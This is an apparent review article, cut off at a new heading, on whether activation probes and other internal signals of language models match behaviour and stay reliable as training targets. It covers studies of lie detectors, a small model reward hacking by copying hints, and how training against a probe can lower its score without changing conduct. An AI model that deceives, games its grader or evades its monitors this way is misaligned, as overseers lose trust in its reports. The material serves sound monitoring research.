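# Do internal model signals track behaviour, and are they stable enough to train on?

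## What an internal signal is and how it is scored

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The model turns each token in the text into a long list of numbers, then revises that list at each of its layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a prompt of 100 tokens produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. The numbers have no labels, and Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to activity in a human brain, which is just as hard to decode by looking at it.

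An internal signal is a quantity computed from a model's activations or output probabilities and used as evidence of some property, such as a request being harmful or an answer being a lie. Researchers first built these signals to study models, and later to monitor them. Some now use them as training targets, which means training the model to raise or lower the signal itself. That only makes sense if the signal closely tracks the behaviour it is meant to indicate (correspondence) and keeps doing so when the prompt, the model or the training changes (stability).

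### Reading an activation

The standard tool is the probe, a small classifier, usually linear, trained to read a property from a model's activations. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted one at each layer of several image-recognition networks to see how early the image's class became easy to read. In ResNet-50, one of these networks, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. They compared their probes to thermometers and insisted that the measurement must not influence the model, so they blocked the gradient (how a small change in each of the network's weights would change some quantity) from running back from the probe into the network. Training on a probe's score removes this safeguard, because the measurement then influences the model.

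To build a probe, a researcher collects labelled examples, say harmful and harmless requests, runs them through the model and saves the activations at a chosen layer. The model itself stays as it was. The researcher then fits a weight for every number in the activation, plus one constant, so that the score

score = w·h + b

comes out high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. Here h is the activation, w the list of weights and b the constant; w·h means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. With an activation of just three numbers, h = (2, 0, 1), weights w = (0.5, −1, 1) and b = −0.5, the score is 1 + 0 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5. Many probes then pass the score through the logistic function, which squeezes it between 0 and 1 (1.5 becomes 0.82).

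Researchers still have to choose which layer and which tokens to read. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, fitted probes at every layer, once on the last token of the prompt and once on the average over all tokens, and kept whichever did best on held-out examples. For the last token of Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer was 15. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) also tries the highest score at any token and the highest rolling average. Trying many such options takes little extra compute, because the model computes its activations anyway to answer. But if researchers use the same examples to choose the layer and to report the result, the best of many layers looks better than it is. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of when models should act or abstain, avoids this by choosing layers using only the training data.

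A simpler way to get a score skips the fitting. Average the activations of the positive examples, average those of the negative ones, and subtract:

v = mean(h | positive) − mean(h | negative)

The result is a direction vector in activation space that represents the concept, and the score of a new input is v·h. A natural threshold between positive and negative is halfway between the two averages. Difference-of-means and logistic regression, the usual way to fit a linear probe, can give quite different directions. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) explains why with a hypothetical case. Suppose a model encodes truth and an unrelated feature along two directions that are not at right angles. Logistic regression tilts its direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature, which helps it classify the examples but moves it away from the direction that encodes truth. However,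 *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that logistic regression's direction may separate the classes better where their averages are a poor guide.

A second model can also describe activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) presents models trained to answer arbitrary questions about another model's activations. In the version that *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) examines, the oracle's prompt names a layer, then has a row of placeholder tokens where the target model's activations are inserted, and ends with the question. A related method, natural language autoencoders, trains the describing model so that another model can rebuild the activation from the description alone. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*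 that these descriptions can contain false details. Descriptions in words can mention properties that nobody thought to label in advance, but to get a score to compare with behaviour, somebody has to ask a yes-or-no question or count how often a theme comes up.

The model's confidence in its output can be measured without a probe. One common measure is entropy, H = −Σ p log p, summed over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Higher entropy means more uncertainty. If the model gives one token 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33 (in natural logarithms), and at 50% each it rises to 0.69. Another measure is the average log-probability of the tokens the model produced. Both are easy to compute, so a probe is of little use unless it outperforms them.

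### Thresholds and error rates

Suppose a probe for deception gives the following scores to eight answers, four of them deceptive. All the numbers are invented.

| Answer | Actual kind | Score | Flagged at 0.5? | Flagged at 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | deceptive | 0.9 | yes | yes |
| B | deceptive | 0.8 | yes | yes |
| C | honest | 0.7 | yes | no |
| D | deceptive | 0.6 | yes | no |
| E | honest | 0.4 | no | no |
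| F | deceptive | 0.3 | no | no |
| G | honest | 0.2 | no | no |
| H | honest | 0.1 | no | no |

The probe flags any input that scores at or above the threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four deceptive answers (a true-positive rate of 75%) and one of the four honest ones (a false-positive rate of 25%). Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false positive but misses a second deceptive answer, so the rates fall to 50% and 0%. Lowering it to 0.25 catches every deceptive answer but also flags half of the honest ones.

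AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. It summarises the scores without requiring a threshold. In the table, the deceptive answer scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, so the AUROC is 13/16, or 0.81. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means negative cases tend to score above positive ones.

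AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a study that reports only AUROC would not show whether the scores themselves are stable. If a change to the model halved every score in the table, the order and the AUROC would stay the same, but no answer would reach 0.5 any more and a monitor with that threshold would flag nothing.

AUROC also doesn't help with choosing the threshold. By default, Goel and colleagues use the threshold that maximises the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. In the table, that difference is 50 percentage points at thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so the choice among them has to depend on how serious a false alarm is. Their alternative is to fix the false-positive rate at about 1% by setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the innocent scores. Even at that rate, a probe run on a million innocent requests will flag about 10,000 of them.

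### Three claims about correspondence

People who write that a signal "corresponds to" a behaviour may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one does not establish the others.

The weakest claim is that the property can be read from the activations. A high AUROC on held-out examples supports it. But probes can read a good deal from almost any network. Alain and Bengio probed an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, and its random layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Belinkov (2021) adds in *Probing Classifiers* that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe's success doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

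A stronger claim is that the score predicts what the model will do, and does so better than the text alone. Goel and colleagues show that a probe can detect a property without predicting behaviour. They gave models multi-step arithmetic problems, some with a wrong answer planted at an early step. A linear probe distinguished corrupted problems from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five set-ups. When the same probe was used to predict which corrupted problems would end in a wrong final answer, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is chance level.

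Comparing a probe with a classifier that reads only the text matters because a prompt's wording often reveals the answer. If most harmful requests in a dataset contain words like "bomb", a program that counts words will find them without looking inside any model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) therefore counts a probe as evidence of internal information only if it beats both always guessing the most common class and a word-counting classifier that reads the prompt. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes with four baselines, including a classifier that uses only surface statistics such as text length. In *Why2Speak*, probes did only modestly better than a word-counting classifier before the model had reasoned about the problem, and much better afterwards. The model seems not to have fully formed its decision when it had only read the prompt,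 and a high score at that stage would mostly have reflected the wording.

The strongest claim is that the behaviour depends on the signal, so that changing the signal inside the model while holding the input fixed changes the behaviour. Showing this requires an intervention, not just probing. Marks and Tegmark derived truth directions from statements about which country a city is in, then added them to the activations of LLaMA-2-13B while it judged whether false statements about Spanish vocabulary were true. On their scale, 0 means that adding the direction had no effect, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. The logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 and the difference-of-means direction 0.77, although the two kinds of probe classified the vocabulary statements about equally well.

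Whether a signal needs to cause behaviour or only predict it depends on how the signal is used. A signal that predicts behaviour without causing it can still work as a monitor. Prediction alone is less reassuring for a training target, because training might lower the signal without changing the behaviour.

### Four kinds of stability

A signal may track behaviour in one setting but stop tracking it when something changes. The most familiar change is a new set of prompts. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious requests in Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, scored 98.8 out of 100 on data like its training data but 7.5 on HarmBench, a separate collection of harmful requests.

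The model may also change. A checkpoint is a saved version of a model at one point in its training, and a later checkpoint may have different activations for the same text. A researcher can keep the old probe unchanged (a frozen probe) or retrain it on the new activations (a refitted probe). Drift is a change in activations that makes an old probe or threshold give wrong results. If a frozen probe fails but a refitted one works, the new activations still contain the information, but in a form the frozen probe can't read reliably.

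A frozen probe usually cannot be reused on a model of a different size. Each activation has 3,072 numbers in Llama-3.2-3B and 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, so the old weights do not fit. Stability across sizes therefore means that the same recipe, repeated on the larger model, finds a signal with the same correspondence. It may not find one. When Marks and Tegmark plotted activations for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y", true and false statements separated in opposite directions for the two kinds of sentence in LLaMA-2-13B, but in a common direction in the 70B model.

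Another test is whether the signal still tracks behaviour when its score becomes a training target. Ordinary further training changes activations for reasons unrelated to the probe. Training on the score favours any change that improves it, including changes that leave the behaviour alone. A signal can pass every test on new prompts and new checkpoints and still fail this one, because none of those tests involves training the model to improve the score.

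### How a signal enters training

Developers mostly train models on their outputs, but an output can look right for the wrong reasons. For example, a model may behave well only because it has noticed signs that someone is watching. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* describes the hope that some of these differences in why a model behaves well are easier to specify through its internals than through its behaviour.

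The most direct way to train on a signal is to add its score to the loss, which training minimises, and let the gradient pass through the activations into the model's weights. For a linear probe, the gradient of the score with respect to the activation is w, so training can lower the score by moving the activation directly against w, whether or not this improves the behaviour.

Reinforcement learning uses the probe less directly. The model writes responses, the probe scores them, and training makes the better-scored responses more likely. The score is only a reward, and no gradient runs through the probe. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) goes further by computing the reward from the activations of the original model rather than those of the model in training. The model in training can then change its reward only by writing something different.

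Developers can also use the score to label training data. They score two responses to the same prompt with a probe, label the better-scoring one as preferred, and train the model on these pairs with an ordinary preference-training method. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) lists earlier work on all three routes, including a loss term against toxicity, rewards against sycophancy and deception, and labels for preference data. On any of these routes, developers must also choose whether to freeze the probe or refit it as the model changes.

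## Why a readable signal may not govern behaviour

A probe with enough freedom can learn a property from whatever the model's activations hold, so a high score doesn't by itself show that the activations hold that property in readable form.

### Control tasks and selectivity

To tell the two apart, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave their probes a second task that the model could not have learned. They worked with ELMo, an early language model, and probes that label each word in a sentence with one of 45 parts of speech. The control task has four steps:

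1. For each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 labels at random. "Dog" might come out as an adverb.
2. Give every occurrence of that word the same label, whatever the sentence.
3. Train a probe of the same design on the same activations to predict these random labels, and test it on new sentences.
4. Subtract: selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

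The probe can only get the random labels right by recognising each word and memorising its label. This is possible because step 2 gives a word the same label every time it appears. If the label were redrawn at random each time, every probe would score at chance on new sentences, and the comparison would be useless.

A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. Because the larger probe can memorise so much, its extra 0.1 points of accuracy are poor evidence about ELMo. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 and lowered accuracy only to 97.2%. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was 0.6 points less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first, but 5.4 points more selective.

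*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for controls but objects to this design. In real text, "love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the ideal probe for that task only memorises. Selectivity is therefore better used as a rough check on the probe than as a measure of what the model has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, still presents it as a baseline. A difference-of-means direction has much less capacity to memorise, but it also needs a control. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found that a direction built to carry no information about whether a prompt is a test still recovered much of the published scores for that property.

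### Information that the model does not use

A model may not use a property even if it is present in the activations. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. One version of the training data contained only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then probed the trained networks for tense, using separate sentences in the past and present tenses.

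In one of these networks, the probe's accuracy was 82.8% after the past-tense training and 82.9% after training on an equally large sample with mixed tenses, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of the information came from the ready-made word vectors that the networks started with, since accuracy fell to about 63% when they started from random vectors. Even then, accuracy was almost the same whether or not the training data varied in tense.

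They also ran a cleaner test with made-up strings of letters. The network had to compare the first letters of two strings, and the letter "c" appeared at random in half of the strings. Probes detected the "c" well above chance, although it was irrelevant to the task. Networks whose activations were made up of fewer numbers held less of this irrelevant information. If that pattern carries over to language models, their activations, with thousands of numbers, have plenty of room for it.

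Those networks predate today's language models, which also hold information that they fail to act on. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials on which a model gave the wrong answer. In one setting, a linear probe on the model's last layer identified the right answer in 73.9% of these trials, 37 times the rate expected by chance.

### Removing the information

A more direct test is to delete the information and see what the model does without it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) fitted a probe for a property, removed the part of each activation that the probe read, and repeated this with new probes until no linear probe beat guessing the most common label. They then ran the rest of the model on the cleaned activations. Because deleting any part of an activation can do damage, they also ran a control that deleted the same number of random directions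 instead.

They tested BERT, an early Google model that predicts words, whose activations have 768 numbers. Three of their six properties show how differently this can turn out:

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
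| Part of speech (12 kinds) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily read the start of a phrase from BERT's internal representations, but BERT predicted words just as well after that information was removed. Removing part-of-speech information did far more harm than removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT also uses grammatical relations, but the evidence is weaker, because removing them meant deleting 738 directions, and deleting that many at random also severely harms prediction. Across all six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the harm from removal.

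"Not used" here means not used from that layer onwards, on that task. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing information about where phrases start lowered its score by 0.8 points, while removing random directions lowered it by 0.3. The model may also have used the information in earlier layers.

Many studies delete only the probe's own direction, which is quicker but doesn't remove the information. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, explains why with a small example. Suppose a model stores the same fact y twice, as h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first number. Deleting the probe's direction sets that number to zero, leaving (0, y). The old probe now fails, but a refitted probe reads y just as accurately from the second number.

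On two simple tasks that require keeping a running tally of a sequence, deleting up to 100 directions removed 78% to 98% of small models' accuracy above chance in nine of ten cases, while deleting the same number of random directions removed at most 4%. Deleting only one direction removed at most 4.9% of their accuracy. An incomplete deletion can therefore make information look irrelevant when the model may depend on it. Even the longer procedure removes only what a linear probe can read, and a model could still use information stored in some other form.

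In the same example, training against a frozen probe could go wrong by erasing the signal from the first number while the model continues to act on the second. A readable direction also may not push behaviour the way its label suggests. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) found that removing a direction that seemed responsible for a model's errors led to more of them.

### When an internal state counts as a belief

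*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for treating an internal state as a belief. Each is a matter of degree, and AUROC is evidence for only some of them.

| Condition | What it requires | What an AUROC can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The scores fit the truth on questions where the model should know the answer | How well the scores rank the true and false statements tested |
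| Coherence | The scores respect logic and don't change when a sentence is reworded | Very little, because AUROC doesn't compare related statements |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across subjects | Some evidence, if researchers test the same probe separately on each new subject |
| Use | The model relies on the state when it produces its output | Nothing |

Accuracy alone has already misled researchers. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes for truth on statements such as "Penguins can fly", none of which contained a negation. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on negated sentences. Negations are easy to add to a dataset, but other correlations with truth are harder to remove. In a list of settled facts, for example, most of the true statements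 are also ones that most Westerners believe, so a probe could be detecting either property.

A probe with a perfect AUROC can still be incoherent. If it gives every true statement 0.9 and every false one 0.8, its AUROC is 1. But if we treat its scores as probabilities, those for a statement and its negation add up to 1.7 rather than 1.

Testing for use takes an intervention, which an AUROC doesn't involve. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest altering the state and checking whether performance suffers.

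By design, the four conditions for belief don't require beliefs to stay stable as training changes the model's weights. That is reasonable when the question is whether a finished model has beliefs, but a signal could meet all four conditions and still be untested as a training target.

### Selecting on a proxy

If a signal tracks behaviour imperfectly, choosing responses by their score on it will improve the score more than the behaviour. This is the mildest form of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when people use them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this form regressional and distinguishes it from cases where the relationship itself breaks down.

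Let S be a response's score and B the quality of the model's conduct, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. If they are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, then

B = 0.6·S + 0.8·e

where e is normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, unrelated to the score. (The 0.8 keeps the variance of B at 1, because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.) Now draw 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score. On average, the highest of 100 normal draws is about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The noise played no part in the choice, so it still averages zero, and the expected conduct of the chosen response is 0.6 × 2.5 = 1.5.

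With 1,000 responses, the highest-scoring one averages 3.2 on score and 1.9 on conduct. The gap between them has grown from 1.0 to 1.3, but conduct is still improving. Within the top 1% of responses by score, the correlation between score and conduct drops to only about 0.23, because the scores are close together while conduct still varies a good deal. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) derives the same kind of proportional loss for reward models, which score responses during training.

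This relatively gentle decline depends on the noise being normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if extreme values are more common in the noise than in the goal, the correlation can turn negative among the highest scores, so that choosing a higher score there tends to mean worse conduct.

### What training changes

All 100 responses in the example came from the same model, the one on which the researcher measured the correlation of 0.6. Training produces a model that writes different responses, and the old measurement doesn't cover those. One way to see the problem is to split the score into its sources:

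S = 0.6·B + 0.8·N

Here N is everything else that affects the probe's score, such as tone or wording, and it is independent of conduct in the original model. The correlation between S and B is again 0.6, so the original responses fit this equation just as well as the first one. But training can now raise the score by changing B, N or both.

Suppose that training raises the average score by 2.5 while minimising the total penalty for changing B and N, where each penalty is proportional to the square of the change. If the penalties for B and N are equal for the same change, conduct improves by 1.5, as it did under selection. If the penalty for B is ten times as large, conduct improves by only about 0.2. If training can't change B at all, the score still rises by 2.5 but conduct doesn't improve. The original correlation is 0.6 in all three cases, so a developer can't use it to predict which one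 will occur.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Longer answers may tend to be better because they contain more information. If a scoring model learns to use length as a sign of quality, selecting answers by its score produces longer answers that are no better.

Training can also change the correlation between score and conduct. If it triples the spread of N, the correlation drops from 0.6 to 0.24, and the earlier formula, which still multiplies by 0.6, overestimates the improvement in conduct. If training instead raises N by the same amount in every response, the correlation stays at 0.6 even though conduct hasn't improved. Developers therefore need to know whether conduct improved along with the score, which a correlation within one checkpoint doesn't show.

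### Whether light optimisation is enough

A modest correlation might still be enough if training optimises the score only lightly. With a correlation of 0.6, keeping the better-scoring of two responses improves expected behaviour by about a third of a standard deviation. *Embedded Agency* also notes that typical outputs avoid the problems that arise outside the range where the correlation holds. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves that for any positive correlation, there is at least one environment where optimising a bound based on the proxy leads to the best policy by the true measure. However, the proof does not guarantee that a developer is working in such an environment.

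If a signal correlates only weakly with behaviour, improving behaviour much takes heavy optimisation. An improvement of one standard deviation requires picking the highest-scoring of about 4 responses if the score correlates perfectly with behaviour, about 13 if the correlation is 0.6, and well over a thousand if it is 0.3.

Light training also doesn't change what the score rewards. When conduct is ten times as hard to change, each one-unit gain in the score comes with only 0.09 units of better conduct, starting from the first step. Stopping early limits the damage if N is harmful, but it doesn't improve the signal.

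Developers would also need to know when to stop training against a probe. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) measures how true reward changes with optimisation pressure, including how far it falls after its peak, in simulated environments where the true reward is known. To find that peak for a language model, developers would have to measure its behaviour separately from the probe throughout training.

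## How well scores match conduct in a single model

The simplest way to test whether scores match conduct is to collect responses from an unchanged model, label what it did in each one and check whether the scores separate responses with different labels. Probes often do this with an AUROC close to 1. A high AUROC is of little use to a developer if a quick look at the text would have distinguished the responses as well, or if the probe fails when the same behaviour takes another form.

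### What the text already gives away

Reward hacking means collecting reward by exploiting a flaw in the grader instead of doing the task. In one small experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small open model from Alibaba, on arithmetic problems. The grader also accepted a wrong answer shown in the prompt as a hint. Within about five training steps, the model had stopped calculating and was copying the hint every time.

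A linear probe on the average activation over the response separated copied answers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.998. But a program that compared the answer with the hint made no mistakes, and classifying answers by the size of the number alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. A probe at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, scored only 0.565. A developer can penalise a hack this visible directly, so there is no reason to train on a probe. When the researcher changed the grader to require written working, the model learned to calculate better instead of faking the working, so the experiment couldn't show whether a probe would catch a well-disguised hack.

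Even a probe that reads the model before it responds can pick up clues from the prompt. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) measured how much the prompt contributes. He gave Llama-3.3-70B 100 requests that conflict mildly with the values most models are trained on, such as writing a cheerful reply to a grieving friend. The model asked a clarifying question in 42 cases and usually answered in the other 58. Other language models classified the responses by majority vote, without knowing which model had written each one.

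He then trained a probe on the activation at the last token of the prompt to predict which requests would get a clarifying question. The probe could easily memorise 100 examples because each activation has 8,192 numbers, so he scored it on held-out examples and repeated the whole procedure 200 times with shuffled labels. With the real labels, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes, where guessing gives 0.5) was 0.83 to 0.87 in the second half of the network. From layer 16 onwards, it was higher than in all 200 shuffled runs.

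The shuffled labels show that the probe found a real pattern, but that pattern might still be a property of the requests rather than of the model's decision. A model is more likely to ask a question when a request is ambiguous, and any competent model probably represents ambiguity. To test this, Jalal-Kamali trained the same kind of probe on Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model that had not produced any of the responses, and it reached 0.72. The small model's activations can't contain the large model's decision, so all of that accuracy must come from the prompts. On these figures, the prompt alone accounts for 22 of the roughly 37 points by which the large model's best probe beat guessing.

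The other 15 points are harder to interpret. They may reflect a decision forming in the 70B model, or, as Jalal-Kamali acknowledges, the larger model may understand the requests in more detail. A better control would be a model of similar size that answers these requests without asking anything. If its activations predicted Llama's questions just as well, the probe would be detecting features of the request rather than a decision to ask. This control tests how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the prompt, much as selectivity tests how much comes from the probe's capacity to memorise. It takes little enough compute to run in most probing studies with open models.

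### One probe, several kinds of lie

Lies are harder to label than clarifying questions, because a false statement is a lie only if it contradicts the model's belief. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) first asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer as its belief. They then asked again under pressure, for example by giving the model a role in which the truth was awkward, and treated a contradictory answer as a candidate lie. GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information about each case and changed about 25% of the labels, but the team still found the result difficult to trust. Some of a detector's apparent errors may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

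A lie probe that transfers perfectly to new subjects may be detecting the prompt template rather than the lie. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography told by Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the probe separated lies from honest answers about science and history with an AUROC of 1. But the lies on all three subjects came from the same prompt template, and the paper suggests a stricter test that changes the format of the deception as well as the subject.

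In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes transfer between kinds of deception in Gemma 2 9B, a Google model. They trained their baseline probe on pairs of examples in which the model's reply is the same factual statement, but the system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) tells the model to pretend to be an honest person in one and a deceptive person in the other. They left out the last five tokens of each reply so that the probe couldn't learn from whether the finished statement was true.

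Across ten datasets of the model's own responses, this probe's AUROC averaged 0.689, with a high of 0.984 on a game in which the prompt openly asks for lies. On questions where the model knew the facts but was under pressure to misstate them, the AUROC was 0.374, well below chance. New probes, each trained and tested within a single dataset, had an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten.

They also wrote system prompts for particular types of deception, such as bluffing and concealment. Using the best of these for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, while the best single probe for all ten datasets reached 0.721. The higher figure is somewhat inflated because they chose the best prompt for each dataset on the same data they used to score it. Even so, a developer who knows which type of deception to worry about can probably do better than one who relies on a general lie detector.

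Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found larger failures in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They tested on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, an existing collection. One of their probes reads the model's answer. Another reads the model after a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", to which the researchers supply the answer "No". They trained both on general examples of honesty and deception. For comparison, they also trained new follow-up probes within each set. These are the AUROCs about two-thirds of the way through the model:

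| Kind of lie | General probe on the answer | General follow-up probe | Follow-up probe trained within the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claiming a false identity when told to, such as being human | 0.84 | 0.55 | 1.00 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender, which the model was told to keep secret | 0.56 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer to a question in a harmful context | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
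| Denying knowledge of how to do something hazardous | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The probes in the last two columns read activations from the same place, so the difference between their scores comes from the training examples. The activations in every set contained the information needed to separate the two classes, but the general probes used the wrong directions. More flexible probes didn't fix this. A probe that could also use products of pairs of numbers in the activation had an average AUROC of 0.42 across the four sets and two depths, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression.

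Choosing another layer didn't fix the problem either. Reading the answer a fifth of the way through the model's layers raised the AUROC on the third kind of lie from 0.31 to 0.64, but lowered it on the first kind from 0.84 to 0.76.

An AUROC of 0.13 means that the lies mostly have lower deception scores than the honest answers, so if a developer rewarded low scores on such questions, training would mostly favour the lies. Reversing the sign of the score would help there, but it would make training favour lies of the first kind, which the same probe tends to score higher than honest answers. At the default threshold of 0.5, the probe flagged 99% of lies of the first kind and none of the last kind.

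The near-perfect scores within each set may show that each kind of lie has its own internal signature, or just that the honest and dishonest examples differ in some more obvious way. In a pair of chess examples from Hopkins and colleagues, the honest example's system prompt describes a chess AI with a rating above 1,800, while the dishonest example's prompt threatens the model with shutdown and deletion if its rating passes 1,200. A detector that responded only to the threat would separate these two examples perfectly without detecting any lie.

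Detectors other than probes can also fail to transfer. Hopkins and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to read a conversation and answer whether it contained a lie, using half of their lie types for training and the other half for testing. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training but levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75 on the others, barely better than asking the original model. Training on more varied lies didn't help. A detector trained on one kind of feigned inability worked on another, feigned weakness at chess, but detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. Superficial similarity between lies predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories did.

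Qwen3-235B, a larger model, did much better without training, reaching an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when asked whether there was a lie. Some of these conversations were easy because the system prompts in a few settings explicitly told the model to lie. Even so, a probe for such lies should be compared with a capable model reading the transcript, since comparing it only with a word-counting classifier would make it look more useful than it is.

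One of the lie types in Hopkins and colleagues' study may not always involve lying. They gave models examples in which a star marked the right answer, then put the star on a wrong one. Models often chose the starred answer and justified it with facts about the subject, without mentioning the star. The study labelled this as lying about reasoning, but it also suggests that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the reason for the choice. In that case the model isn't concealing anything, and no probe could detect concealment, however good its training data.

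Role-play causes similar problems. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tests eight earlier linear probes on false statements that a model makes while playing a character, and reports failures. The probes differ mainly in their training data, and some that their developers call deception probes are trained to detect lies. An actor who says something false on stage isn't lying to the audience. Whether a probe is wrong to flag such lines depends on what the developer wants to catch. Developers need to decide this before they train a model against the probe, because training may otherwise discourage fiction as well as deceit.

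### Probes for Gemini when inputs get longer

The failures so far involved new forms of a behaviour, but a probe can also fail when only the surrounding text changes. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report this in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, which describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash, using short prompts that experts had labelled as attacks or as harmless. They then inserted attack requests into prompts filled with computer code, close to Gemini's limit of about a million tokens. As baselines, they used language models prompted to classify the text.

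| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest average in any ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

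Averaging the token scores fails on long prompts because the harmless tokens outweigh the attack. If a 1,000-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt scores 10 per token and every other token scores −1, the average is about −0.99, almost the same as without the attack. Taking the highest running average avoids this but raises more false alarms, because a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens has many chances to produce a high score by accident. The windowed attention probe balances missed attacks and false alarms better. Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts, which cut its miss rate on them to 1.3% but raised the training cost 22-fold.

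The windowed probe was nearly as accurate overall as prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Its error was 2.6%, against 2.0% for Flash, on a measure that gives the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Using Flash for the 8% of cases where the probe was least certain gave a lower error than either alone, although the error bars are wide. The probe still had difficulty with other changes in the input. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, almost twice as many as Flash did.

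These results concern the user's request rather than the model's conduct, since Gemini might either refuse or comply with a request that the probe flags. This hardly matters for a monitor that blocks dangerous requests. But the score would be a poor training target, because the user writes the prompt and training can't change it. Training could lower the score on a given attack only by changing how the model represents it, perhaps making the attack look more like an ordinary request.

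### Suspicion of a test that the model doesn't voice

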